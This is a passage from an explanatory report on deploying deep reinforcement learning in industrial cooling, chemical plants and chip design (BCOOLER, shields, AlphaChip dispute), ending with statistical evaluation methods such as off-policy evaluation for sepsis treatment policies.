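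A limit also applies only to the sensor's reading, which may be wrong. In one case the shared water pipe had an upper limit of 45°F, but a chiller's own thermometer read two degrees higher than the one in the pipe. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the water in the pipe to a measured 45°F. A person reviewing that setting might well have called it a mistake. But if the thermometer in the pipe had been the faulty one, its reading would have stayed within the limit while the water was too warm.

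The people who ran the buildings found it hard to write the limits. They could tell whether something was wrong in a given situation, but they had never had to list every such situation in advance. Some rules contradicted each other and left BCOOLER with no permitted action. Others forbade things that the conventional program did routinely. The team found these by comparing the two controllers' decisions, and worked with Trane to relax them.

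The team also took the decision of how many chillers to run away from the neural networks and wrote rules for it by hand. Chillers must not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so this decision requires looking much further ahead than the others.

BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than the conventional program at the university and 13% less at the other site. This is stronger evidence than Google's earlier comparison because the two controllers alternated days for three months at each site, and the team compared only hours with similar weather and demand. The team had also tuned the conventional program first, which made it harder to beat. The savings were smaller in hot weather and at high demand, when the machines were already near full capacity and BCOOLER had fewer options. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* stresses that these were two trials, not a lasting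 rollout.

### Why a limit on the average does not protect every step

Researchers often build safety limits into the training objective instead. The standard version, a constrained Markov decision process, adds a cost c to the usual reward r:

maximise E[Σ γ<sup>t</sup> r<sub>t</sub>] subject to E[Σ γ<sup>t</sup> c<sub>t</sub>] ≤ d

E is the expected value, or the average over many runs, and d is the largest average cost the designers will accept. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) points out that this objective still allows individual violations.

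Suppose a constraint allows a server room to be too hot for an average of one five-minute step per day, without discounting. One policy lets the room overheat for one step every day. Another keeps it cool for 99 days and then lets it overheat for 100 steps in a row, which is more than eight hours. Both average one step a day, so both satisfy the constraint, but the second could ruin the servers.

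Setting d, the limit on the average cost, to zero would in theory rule out every violation, since the cost is never negative. But the training software estimates that average from a limited number of runs, and a rare violation may not occur in any of them.

A common way to train such a policy is to subtract a fine from the reward:

reward − λ × (cost − d)

The training software raises the penalty λ while the average cost is above the limit d and lowers it when the cost is below. The policy therefore has to break the limit for some time before the penalty becomes high enough to stop it. This is harmless in a simulator but not in a chemical plant. According to the survey, process plants usually need every step to be safe, both during and after training, whereas standard methods mostly control the average cost of a policy that has finished training.

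Some newer methods limit the probability that a run contains any violation. This is closer to what a plant needs, but even a small probability adds up across many sites. If each of twenty sites has a 1% chance of a violation on any day, the company should expect one about every five days.

Designers can also fix the size of the fine themselves. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a commercial data centre in China. For each temperature sensor in the aisles that supply cold air to the servers, their reward function subtracts an amount proportional to

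ln(1 + e<sup>temperature − limit</sup>)

The penalty is 0.05 at three degrees below the limit, 0.69 at the limit, and 3.05 at three degrees above it. The policy therefore starts losing reward before the room is too hot, but a large enough energy saving could still outweigh the penalty. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues decided against such penalties because they found it very hard to get people to say how large each one should be.

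### Shields and the models behind them

A shield is a separate program that blocks or replaces unsafe actions, whatever the policy has learned. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two places to put it. A shield in front of the policy gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. A shield behind the policy checks the chosen action and replaces it only if it is unsafe. Both can work during and after training.

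The designers first write the safety rules in a formal language that can express sequences of events. One of the paper's examples is that a valve, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds. The designers also need a simplified model of the plant that includes everything the real plant might do. An algorithm then treats the problem as a game in which the plant always makes the worst move the model allows. It finds the situations in which no choice of actions can guarantee that the rules are kept, and the shield blocks any action that could lead to one of them.

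The shield must act before the system reaches a safety limit. Suppose a tank must never hold more than 100 litres, and its valve, once opened, can let in up to six litres before it can close again. An alarm at 100 litres would come too late, so the shield has to keep the valve closed whenever the tank holds more than 94 litres.

But if the real valve lets in three litres a second, opening it when the tank holds 94 litres can bring the total to 103 and make the tank overflow, even though the shield worked as designed. The guarantee covers only the rules people wrote down, and it holds only if the plant behaves as the model allows.

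A shield needs a good model of the system, whereas the Blocker that watched the Atari games needed examples of what a person would block. For many industrial systems, nobody has such a model. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that builds the model and computes the shield before training, with a threshold the user can adjust. The user does not have to write or even look at the model. This is convenient in the paper's demonstrations, which are small grid worlds where an agent has to avoid lava or a pursuer, because the software can extract the rules from the program that runs the world. In a real plant, an engineer would have to check the model against the equipment.

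BCOOLER's filter resembles a shield placed in front of the policy, but it relied on learned predictions because the team had no accurate simulator of the chilled-water plants. The filter also sometimes left no safe action, whereas a correctly built shield always leaves at least one.

### Returning to the conventional controller

The conventional program ran the building by default, and BCOOLER could take over only after an operator at the building-management system flipped a switch. Control returned to the conventional program automatically if BCOOLER had no permitted action or broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount. The researchers or Trane could also switch BCOOLER off whenever they were uncomfortable with its recommendations, and Trane then had to flip the switch again before it could resume.

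Google's data centres had a similar arrangement, with continuous monitoring and a gradual transfer of control to avoid disturbing the equipment. An operator's command always overrode the software's.

A fallback ensures that a familiar controller takes over, but this may happen too late. BCOOLER's automatic exit after a broken limit could shorten a violation but not prevent it. That is acceptable for an office that gets a little too warm, but would be much less so for a chemical reaction that speeds up as it heats, because the conventional controller might be unable to stop it by then.

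The fallback must also keep working. In the BCOOLER trial, the conventional program ran every other day, so any fault in it would soon have shown. If the learned controller were installed permanently, the conventional program might sit unused for months while people replaced pumps and sensors. An operator could guard against this by returning control to the conventional program on a schedule, though this would sacrifice some energy savings. The manual switch helps only if operators notice failures soon enough to use it.

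### Frozen policies and scheduled retraining

The simplest way to deal with continual learning is to freeze the policy, so that the system stops learning once it is deployed. Whittlestone and colleagues expected most early deployments to work this way, but warned that there were no adequate methods for verifying that even a frozen system was safe.

A frozen policy also cannot adapt when the equipment changes. Dirt and mineral deposits make a chiller less efficient over months or years, and cleaning it restores its efficiency at once. Thermometers drift until someone recalibrates them, and then their readings jump.

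As a compromise, the BCOOLER team retrained the system's networks every day on all the data collected so far, so the system learned from each day's results but did not change between decisions. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* describes a deep RL controller for acidity in open algae tanks. Like the controller in the Indiana house, it first imitated a conventional controller and then adjusted itself daily.

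Scheduled retraining gives people a chance to test a new version and reject it, but the test has to measure more than prediction error. Early versions of BCOOLER's networks predicted energy use well but ignored the settings they were supposed to choose. The conventional program had nearly always used the same settings, so the networks could predict energy use from the weather and the building's demand alone. The usual measure of prediction error did not reveal the problem.

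The team therefore wrote a few dozen tests based on what engineers knew about the equipment. For example, when a building needs little cooling, running two chillers should use more energy than running one. The team decided whether to deploy a new model mainly by its combined score on these tests. To fix some of the remaining errors, they trained only on data from BCOOLER's decisions, although they had about ten times as much from the conventional program. BCOOLER had used a wider range of settings, so the effect of each one was clearer in its data.

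This means people check policies instead of decisions. If twenty sites retrain daily and an engineer needs an hour to check each new policy, the checking takes 20 hours a day. Weekly retraining would cut that to an average of less than three, but each policy could then be up to a week out of date. That is probably fine if mineral deposits are building up, but not if someone recalibrated a thermometer this morning.

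### Industrial systems in 2025 and 2026

Several companies now let reinforcement learning control industrial equipment directly, but each gives it a limited part of the plant.

Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a policy that sets the airflow into the company's data centres. Meta thought it too risky to let the policy learn on the live system, so it trained the policy in a physics-based simulator, starting from real records. In a pilot that began in 2021, the policy cut the fans' energy use by 20% and water use by 4% on average. In 2024, Meta was extending the approach to its other existing data centres.

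The Chinese data centre expanded its policy's control gradually. Zhan and colleagues trained the policy only on past records, because an accurate simulator of a server room is very hard to build. The data centre's operator first let them control just four of the 11 cooling units in a room. Once that had worked, the operator let the policy control six units and then all 11, setting a fan speed and a water valve on each.

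Over more than 2,000 hours in 2024, the policy saved 14% to 21% of the cooling energy and broke no safety limits. That is a good record, but it doesn't rule out occasional violations. If they happened at random about once every four weeks, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in that time. For much of the trial, the policy controlled only some of the units. The highest savings came from tests in which it controlled all of them, which lasted one day in one room and a little over two days in the other.

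The savings figure covers the energy used by the room's air-cooling units, relative to the energy the servers used. It leaves out the machines that chill the water. The policy tended to run the fans more slowly and open the cold-water valves slightly more, which shifts some of the work to those machines, though Zhan and colleagues expect that effect to be small. On a small test system with a stricter temperature limit, the team's policy kept the air cool enough, while two other reinforcement-learning methods used less energy than some of their rivals but let the air get too warm.

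The main examples in chemical plants come from Yokogawa, a Japanese automation company whose method uses reinforcement learning without a deep neural network. Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials, a chemical company, had formally adopted the software after the software had controlled a distillation column for almost a year. It operates two valves, and Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes it as a normal part of the plant's operation.

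A larger case followed at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) reports that several coordinated agents directly control the removal of acid gases from natural gas there. The agents were trained in a simulator, tested, and then connected to the plant's existing control system so that its safety functions would still apply. They took over in three phases.

| Site | What the policy controls | What remains outside its control |
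|---|---|---|
| Meta's data centres | The target for airflow | Separate control of temperature and humidity |
| Data centre in China | Fans and water valves on up to 11 cooling units per room | The temperature of the water supply and the servers' workload |
| ENEOS Materials | Two valves on a distillation column | The rest of the plant |
| Fadhili gas plant | The core of the acid gas removal process | The plant's existing safety functions |

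Engineers can also limit what the software decides. In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, Brandner and Lucia (2025) use it to choose the numbers in an operating recipe, a set of steps that simple controllers then carry out. An operator can read the recipe before anyone uses it, which is impossible with a neural network that reacts to every new reading. The method came close to the performance of an optimal controller in a simulated reactor for making polymers, but they have not shown that it works in a real reactor.

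Not every new "AI" cooling project uses reinforcement learning. According to Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres*, the two companies planned a trial for July 2026 of software that predicts how hot servers will get and adjusts the cooling, which can be done without reinforcement learning.

The results from Fadhili are early and come from the company that sells the software. Yokogawa reports that the plant used 10% to 15% less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the acid gases, and about 5% less electricity. It also lists a large drop in manual interventions as a benefit. The process may now need less correction, or operators may have stopped correcting it when they should. To tell which, Aramco would have to check how often the process needed a correction that nobody made.

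## What does chip design show about checking what deep RL produces?

When a deep RL policy lays out a computer chip, engineers can study the layout before anything depends on it, whereas a cooling controller has to act again within five minutes. The engineers can test the layout in software, change it or discard it, and manufacturing doesn't start for months. Human checking should therefore work at least as well here as anywhere else in deep RL.

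Google's engineers have accepted more than 50 layouts from a deep RL system called AlphaChip and put them into the company's own chips. But researchers have argued since 2021 about whether AlphaChip is better than older methods, and inspecting the layouts has not settled the question.

### Where the large components go

A chip consists of dozens of blocks, such as memory controllers and computing cores. Each block contains tiny logic gates called standard cells, possibly millions of them, and much larger components called macros, such as memories. A netlist records which components need to be wired together.

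Macro placement means deciding where the macros go, which engineers usually do before software places the standard cells and routes the wires. Poor placement makes the wires longer, which uses more power and delays signals.

Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) estimate in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, the *Nature* paper on AlphaChip, that 1,000 clusters of components can be arranged on a grid of 1,000 squares in more than 10<sup>2,500</sup> ways. Their figure for Go is 10<sup>360</sup>. They write that designers spend months on placement, partly because design software can take up to 72 hours to evaluate one layout.

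After routing, that evaluation shows engineers how much wire the block needs, how much power it will use, whether the layout breaks any manufacturing rules and whether its signals arrive on time. A signal must reach the next part of the circuit within one tick of the chip's clock. The software reports how late the slowest signal is (the worst negative slack) and the combined lateness of all late signals (the total negative slack). If a signal is too late, the engineers can send the layout back.

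### How AlphaChip works

AlphaChip puts one macro at a time on a grid. Its observations include the netlist, the sizes of the components and the partial layout so far, and its action is to choose a square for the next macro. The software rules out squares that would break fixed limits on density. Once the last macro is down, a conventional program places clusters of standard cells by treating the wires as springs that pull connected components together. Only then does the policy receive a reward:

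reward = −wire length − λ × congestion − γ × density

All three quantities are quick estimates. The usual estimate of wire length is the width plus the height of the smallest rectangle that contains a set of connected components. Components in a rectangle 3 millimetres by 4 therefore count as 7 millimetres of wire, whatever route the wire later takes. Congestion is how many wires will need the same space, and density is how crowded each part of the grid is. The weights λ and γ set how much congestion and density count in the sum. Without the minus signs, the sum is the proxy cost, and lower is better.

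Training needs a fast estimate because the policy learns from so many layouts. With the settings in the code that Google later released, a run of the suggested length goes through 200 rounds of 256 layouts, or about 51,000 layouts. Even if design software could evaluate each one in an hour, evaluating them one after another would take almost six years.

The policy also learns from earlier designs. Mirhoseini and colleagues pre-trained it for 48 hours on 20 blocks, then tested it on five blocks from Google's AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). They trained it further on each of the five for up to six hours. In a separate test on Ariane, an open processor design, a pre-trained policy converged on a layout more than 30 hours sooner than one trained from scratch.

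### A better score for a worse layout

The reward has no term for timing. A layout with short wires and little crowding will often be fast too, but a chip's speed depends on its slowest signals, and the proxy cost treats all wires alike. Some invented numbers show how a layout with a lower proxy cost can still be slower. They weight congestion and density at one half each, as later tests of AlphaChip did.

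| | Layout A | Layout B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated wire length | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Density | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Congestion | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Proxy cost | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Slowest signal after routing | 120 picoseconds late | 10 picoseconds early |

Suppose the clock ticks every 1,000 picoseconds (a picosecond is a trillionth of a second). Layout A has less wire and crowding than layout B, but its slowest signal takes 1,120 picoseconds to cross the whole block. The same signal takes 990 picoseconds in layout B. Training would favour layout A because it has less wire and crowding, but an engineer would reject it because the signal would arrive after the next tick.

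*An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, 2023; rewritten with new experiments in 2025) gives a real example using BlackParrot, a processor with 220 macros, in an older 45-nanometre manufacturing process. One rival method is simulated annealing, a 1980s technique that makes small random changes to a layout. It keeps the improvements but also accepts some changes for the worse, so that it does not get stuck.

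| Source of the layout | Proxy cost | Wire (metres) | Slowest signal (picoseconds late) | Total lateness (nanoseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 230 | 3,013 |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 | 230 | 1,487 |
| Cadence's commercial placer | 1.024 | 23.1 | 144 | 356 |
| RePlAce, an academic program | 1.151 | 26.9 | 191 | 868 |
| Human experts | 1.263 | 25.9 | 97 | 322 |

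The human layout has the best timing despite having the worst proxy cost. Simulated annealing has the best proxy cost but by far the most total lateness.

The San Diego team also took 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane, all with fairly low proxy costs, and measured how well the proxy ranked them. In a random pair, the layout with the lower proxy cost would need less wire about 70% of the time, but its slowest signal would be less late only about 53% of the time, little better than chance.

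In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) objected to an earlier version of this test because it left out layouts with high proxy costs. The newer version leaves them out too, so it tests only how well the proxy guides choices among good layouts. A proxy that does this poorly can still steer training away from terrible ones. Goldie and colleagues add that weak proxies are normal in machine learning, since language models learn by predicting the next word. That is a fair defence of using a weak proxy in training, but it makes checking the routed result more important.

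### What Google reported

The *Nature* paper reports mixed results for AlphaChip on the five TPU blocks, although it says AlphaChip produced layouts "superior or comparable" to those of human designers on every key measure, in under six hours. The slowest signal was less late in AlphaChip's layouts than in the human ones on all five blocks, but total lateness was greater on three. AlphaChip's layouts used less power on three blocks and less wire on three. The measurements were also taken before the design software had finished routing.

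Google then used the method in production. According to Goldie and colleagues, AlphaChip supplied 10 layouts for the TPU v5e, 15 for the v5p, 25 for the next generation, Trillium, and seven for Axion, a general-purpose data-centre processor. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* (2024) reports that AlphaChip's advantage over human designers in wire length grew with each TPU generation. It also quotes MediaTek, a chip company that extended the method for its own designs.

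Goldie and colleagues recall that the TPU engineers took a long time to trust AlphaChip's layouts, even after it was beating human experts on the measurements. Google also has little reason to put bad layouts into chips its AI business depends on. Production use is therefore good evidence that the layouts were sound, but weaker evidence that nothing else would have done as well.

### The dispute

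Outsiders could not repeat the *Nature* experiment. Google released code in 2022 but kept the TPU blocks secret. The San Diego team rebuilt some missing parts of the software and ran Google's method on public designs. In a 2023 conference paper, the team reported that simulated annealing and a commercial tool generally did better.

Markov (2024), in *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, combined that study with an unpublished one from inside Google and listed weaknesses in the *Nature* paper. The six-hour figure excluded 48 hours of pre-training. Five blocks is a small sample, given how much timing results vary. The paper did not describe how skilled the human designers were or how much effort they put in. Markov also doubted the method, because AlphaChip places macros one by one, whereas simulated annealing can keep swapping and shifting them.

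Goldie and colleagues replied that the San Diego team had not tested AlphaChip as described in *Nature*. They said the team had skipped pre-training, which they compared to judging the Go program AlphaGo by a version that had never seen a game. They also said it had used eight graphics processors instead of 16, had used 26 programs instead of 512 to collect experience, and had stopped training too early. The team's designs used 45- and 12-nanometre processes, while Google worked at 7 nanometres and below, where wires become congested sooner.

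The objection about pre-training was serious because learning from earlier chips is the method's main selling point. Each side also complained that it could not repeat the other's experiment. Goldie and colleagues said the San Diego team had not supplied the netlists they needed to do so, despite more than ten requests.

Two publishers intervened without resolving the technical question. *Nature* placed a warning on the Google paper in 2023 and investigated. In September 2024 it removed the warning and published an addendum with more detail about the method. Goldie and colleagues see this as vindication, while Markov objects that the addendum's new results cover only one more secret block. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which published Markov's article, has since attached an expression of concern to the article and says it is investigating the content and "transparency of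 disclosure".

Goldie and colleagues complained that Markov did not disclose that he had co-written one of the two studies he reviewed, or that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. That is a reason to treat his summary with care, but it does not affect the San Diego measurements, which anyone can examine separately.

### The second San Diego study

The San Diego team answered most of the objections with new experiments. It started from the policy that Google pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks and released in 2024. It trained for 400 rounds on each design, twice the number Google suggests, and tried again when training failed. It also used 256 programs to collect experience and added 7-nanometre versions of its three designs, based on a free academic model of a 7-nanometre process.

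The team used eight graphics processors because Google researchers had recommended that number in a later paper. It also tested its set-up on a version of Ariane, the only 7-nanometre design Google has made public. Its pre-trained AlphaChip reached a proxy cost of 0.761 on that design, compared with 0.787 in Google's published run, so the team was probably running the software correctly.

It then had commercial software route every layout. For the 7-nanometre designs, the results were:

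| Source of the layout | Ariane: wire (m) | Ariane: total lateness (ns) | BlackParrot: wire (m) | BlackParrot: total lateness (ns) | MemPool Group: wire (m) | MemPool Group: total lateness (ns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 1.01 | 105 | 8.88 | 1,449 | 27.2 | 629 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.89 | 141 | 7.27 | 425 | 26.9 | 941 |
| Cadence's placer | 0.84 | 146 | 6.10 | 240 | 23.3 | 225 |
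| Human experts | 1.18 | 82 | 6.52 | 357 | 24.6 | 193 |

In all nine combinations of design and process, Cadence's placer needed less wire than AlphaChip, and the human layouts had less total lateness than AlphaChip's. AlphaChip did better against simulated annealing. It needed more wire in seven of the nine cases but had less total lateness in five, according to the published table (the paper's text gives six). It also had less total lateness than Cadence's placer in three cases.

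AlphaChip was also much slower. For BlackParrot at 45 nanometres it took 64 hours, compared with 11 for simulated annealing and 20 minutes for Cadence's placer. Some of that gap comes from the extra rounds of training and from the team's equipment, which the team estimates was 2.6 times slower than the set-up Google suggests. Dividing AlphaChip's time by 2.6 would still leave it slower than both.

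Goldie and colleagues had called the comparison with Cadence unfair because the software came out years after their method. The San Diego team therefore tried versions 19.1, 20.1 and 21.1 on the 7-nanometre Ariane. The two older versions, which predate the *Nature* paper, used 0.88 metres of wire, less than AlphaChip's 1.01. All three versions had greater total lateness than AlphaChip.

The study has gaps. Google's public 7-nanometre design lacks the timing data needed for full routing, so the team could only compare estimated wire lengths. Simulated annealing and Cadence's placer both did better than AlphaChip on that measure. The same was true of an enlarged version with 532 macros, which the team built because Google says it has used AlphaChip on blocks with more than 500. The academic 7-nanometre model may also differ from a real factory's process in ways that matter.

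Pre-training remains the largest uncertainty. The policies that the San Diego team pre-trained did worse than the one Google released, and training failed on some larger or more varied sets of designs. The team does not know how much more computing would fix this. Google may have in-house policies pre-trained on better data, but nobody outside the company can test them. As of November 2025, the team knew of no published work by outsiders that had reproduced the *Nature* results.

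### ChiPBench

The gap between proxy and result also appears in placement algorithms other than AlphaChip. In *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2024) built the ChiPBench test suite from 20 open circuits, including processors, graphics chips and microcontrollers. They ran six placement algorithms, two of which use reinforcement learning, and took each layout through the full design process with free software. They did not test AlphaChip, and only eight of the circuits contain macros.

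This table gives four of the results for macro placement. A score of 1 matches the free software's standard method, and lower is better.

| Algorithm | Estimated wire length between macros | Final wire length | Total lateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireMask-EA (evolutionary search) | 0.647 | 1.099 | 0.995 |
| ChiPFormer (reinforcement learning) | 0.681 | 1.024 | 1.355 |
| AutoDMP (gradient-based) | 0.698 | 0.950 | 1.540 |
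| MaskPlace (reinforcement learning) | 1.681 | 1.148 | 0.978 |

WireMask-EA cut the estimated wire length by 35%, but its final layout used 10% more wire. MaskPlace had by far the highest estimate but the least total signal lateness. AutoDMP reduced the final wire length, but its signals arrived later. In one Ariane layout, Wang and colleagues attribute this delay to the design software adding fewer buffers, the components that boost signals along the wire.

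In the published version of their paper, Wang and colleagues (2025) call the final results of AI-based placement unsatisfactory. They point out that researchers often overlook the regularity of the layout and how data flow through the circuit. Experienced designers consider both, although they may find it hard to express what they do as a formula.

### Learning from experts' layouts

If designers cannot write down what makes a layout good, software may be able to learn it from their finished work. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, collected 50 expert-assisted layouts of one chip design from each of two public test suites. A finished layout does not show the order in which someone placed the macros, so the researchers assumed an order and split each layout into steps. They then trained a reward model to score each step.

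Two methods were tried for learning a reward from an expert's chip layout. One treats the layout as a demonstration and looks for a reward that would explain it. The other assumes that the expert's position for a macro is better than a random one and learns from those comparisons, much as a chatbot's reward model learns from raters' choices. Both give the policy a reward after it places each macro, whereas AlphaChip gets one only at the end.

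On superblue1, a design used to train the reward models, the two new policies had 1.2 and 1.3 times the experts' total lateness. MaskPlace, which uses the same policy network but a reward based on wire length, had 2.4 times the experts' total. The change in reward therefore accounts for most of the improvement. On seven other designs from the same suite, the demonstration method ranked first of five methods on average for wire length, congestion and total lateness, but third for the slowest signal. That comparison included no expert layouts.

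Chen and colleagues also tested whether the reward models could identify an expert's choice among random alternatives. The one trained on comparisons did so every time on superblue1, but only 9% of the time on superblue18, a very different design. An untrained model did equally well there. An engineer who saw only the first score would have trusted the model too much. Yet the policy trained with that reward model produced the superblue18 layout with the best worst-case timing of the five methods. Agreement with experts is itself a proxy, and it can make a reward model look better or worse than it is.

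Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise Can Be Helpful for Reinforcement Learning-based Macro Placement*, instead give the software some of the designers' rules directly, such as keeping macros near the edges and grouping related ones. Their system also uses results from later design stages to revise its layouts, as a human designer would. They report 33% less total lateness on average than with the next best method. Using those later results addresses the proxy's weakness more directly than imitation does, but each round of feedback takes longer to obtain.

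### AI in commercial chip design

Companies that sell chip-design software have been unenthusiastic about reinforcement learning for this kind of task. Thomas Andersen, a vice president at Synopsys, said in 2026 that attempts to use it in core design algorithms had not "really panned out". Synopsys competes with AlphaChip, so Andersen is not neutral, but the company would also profit from a better placement method if it had one.

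The newest commercial AI products are for parts of chip design other than placement. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) cites two announced in February 2026, Cadence's ChipStack AI Super Agent and a set of AI agents for Siemens's Questa One software. Both are for designing circuits and verifying that they do what their designers intended. They show that chip companies are adopting AI, but they are not evidence for or against learned placement.

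### Judging a layout and judging a method

An engineer can inspect a routed layout and tell whether it is good enough to manufacture, but someone has to run another method on the same design to learn whether that method would do better. In the 7-nanometre BlackParrot test, an engineer inspecting AlphaChip's layout would find that its slowest signal is 201 picoseconds late, on a clock that ticks every 850 picoseconds. Cadence's placer, run on the same design, produced a layout in 39 minutes with 31% less wire and a slowest signal 111 picoseconds late.

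In May 2020, Google compared layouts from AlphaChip, human experts and two leading commercial placers on 20 TPU blocks, according to Goldie and colleagues. The engineer responsible for each block ranked the layouts using final measurements, without knowing which method had produced which. Seven other experts then reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial placer on 13 blocks, lost on four and tied on three. Against the other, it won on 15, lost on one and tied on four.

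This was a careful design, because the reviewers could compare alternatives and could not favour a method they liked. If the two methods had been equally good, a result of 13 to 4 or better would have occurred only about 2% of the time. But the blocks are secret, and Goldie and colleagues say standard licences forbid them to publish comparisons with the commercial tools, so outsiders cannot tell why the result differs from San Diego's. AlphaChip may do better on TPU blocks, which resemble its practice data, or the commercial tools may have had poor settings.

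Shared tests would help distinguish between these explanations. Communications of the ACM's *Updates Spark Uproar* reports that the magazine asked Google and DeepMind for AlphaChip's results on benchmarks and did not receive any. The San Diego team has published its designs and scripts, with Cadence's permission, so others can run their own methods on the same cases.

The number of layouts in production cannot replace such tests. Suppose engineers try three equally good methods on each of 75 blocks and keep the best layout for each block. Each method will produce about 25 of the layouts they keep, so a method can have many layouts in production without being better than the others. The engineers would still be right to use all three, because the best of three layouts is usually better than any one method's first attempt.

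## Which evaluation tools are missing?

The dispute over AlphaChip has continued for lack of results on shared tests, even though engineers can measure a chip layout before manufacturing. Policies for treating patients or moving machines around people are harder to judge in advance because their results depend on how people respond, and their worst failures may be too rare to appear in testing.

A hospital or company that wants to deploy such a policy can choose from several evaluation methods, most borrowed from statistics. These methods work well when there are many independent trials, or records of decisions much like the policy's own, but deployments among people often have neither.

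### Would another training run give the same result?

Deep RL training uses a random number generator to set the network's starting parameters and choose its exploratory actions. The generator starts from a number called the seed. Early random choices affect which experiences the network learns from, so two runs that differ only in their seed can produce policies of very different quality.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2018) showed how misleading this can be. The researchers trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the random seed, then split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves were so far apart that they could have come from different algorithms. Published implementations of the same algorithm also gave very different results.

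Advice on reporting has improved since then. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues recommended giving an uncertainty range with every score and showing the results of all the runs. They also recommended the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results so that one lucky run has less influence.

That helps a researcher who wants to know which algorithm is usually better, but it can hide rare failures that a deployer needs to know about. Suppose one algorithm scores 80 in all ten runs, while another scores 90 in nine and 0 in the tenth. The second has the higher average (81) and the higher interquartile mean (90, because that measure excludes the failed run). But a company that used the second algorithm to train a separate policy for each of twenty buildings should expect two of the policies to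 fail completely.

If policies are frozen, the company can test each one before installing it. It can also train ten and keep the best, as long as it tests that one again, because the highest of ten scores is probably partly luck.

A policy that learns from people after release can't be checked this way, because nobody can repeat the same months with the same users. Gazi and colleagues describe research on a simple bandit algorithm that assumes a straight-line relationship between what it observes and the reward. When the true relationship is curved, the algorithm's probability of choosing an action in a given situation may never settle and can move in different directions in repeated runs. Two trials of the same health app with similar participants could therefore end with different policies and estimates of whether its messages help.

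Designers may still choose a simple method on purpose, as the HeartSteps team did. Gazi and colleagues regard the balance between earning reward and getting repeatable results as an open question.

### Judging a policy from other people's decisions

A hospital may have thousands of records of how doctors treated patients and want to know how a new policy would have done. Off-policy evaluation tries to answer this without treating anyone. Its basic method, importance sampling, gives more weight to records in which the doctors did what the new policy would do:

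V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub> G<sub>i</sub>, where w<sub>i</sub> = Π<sub>t</sub> π(a<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>) / b(a<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>)

Here n is the number of records and G<sub>i</sub> is the total reward in record i. Each decision has a ratio, which is the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action divided by the doctors' probability b of taking it. The weight w<sub>i</sub> is the product of these ratios over all decisions in the record. If doctors gave a certain dose half the time and the new policy would always give it, the ratio is 2, because each record with that dose also represents a patient who did not get it.

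When the new policy always picks a single action in each situation, one disagreement makes the whole weight zero. Suppose 10,000 records contain 20 decisions each, and every decision has a 0.8 chance of matching the new policy. The chance that all 20 match is 0.8<sup>20</sup>, or about 1.15%. That leaves about 115 usable records, each weighted about 87 times. Small changes in agreement make a large difference:

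| Chance that each decision matches | Usable records out of 10,000 | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3,585 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 1,216 | 8.2 |
| 0.8 | 115 | 87 |
| 0.5 | Almost certainly none | About 1 million |

If 98 of the 115 patients survived, the estimated survival rate would be 85%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 78% to 91%. With all 10,000 records, the interval would extend less than one percentage point either way. Saving three more patients in every hundred would be a major medical advance, but 115 records are too few to detect it. The policies that differ most from current practice might improve on it most, but they are also the hardest to evaluate.

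The best-known dispute over such estimates concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) trained a policy on about 17,000 hospital admissions. Every four hours, the policy chose one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and drugs that raise blood pressure. It used a table of 750 patient states instead of a deep network, but the evaluation problem is the same. On about 79,000 admissions from a separate database, the team estimated that the policy would do better than the doctors. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the policy's recommendations.

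The mortality comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. A mildly ill patient may need little of either treatment, so the doctor and the policy agree and the patient recovers. In a crisis, doctors may try unusual doses that the policy would not have chosen, and more of those patients die. Patients would then survive more often when the doctor and the policy agreed, even if the policy's advice made no difference.

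In *Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), some of whom had worked on the sepsis policy, advise readers to ask whether the software had access to everything that influenced the doctors, how many records actually support the estimate, and whether the policy would behave as intended on future patients. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) examined the doses the policy would have given individual patients and questioned whether they made clinical sense.

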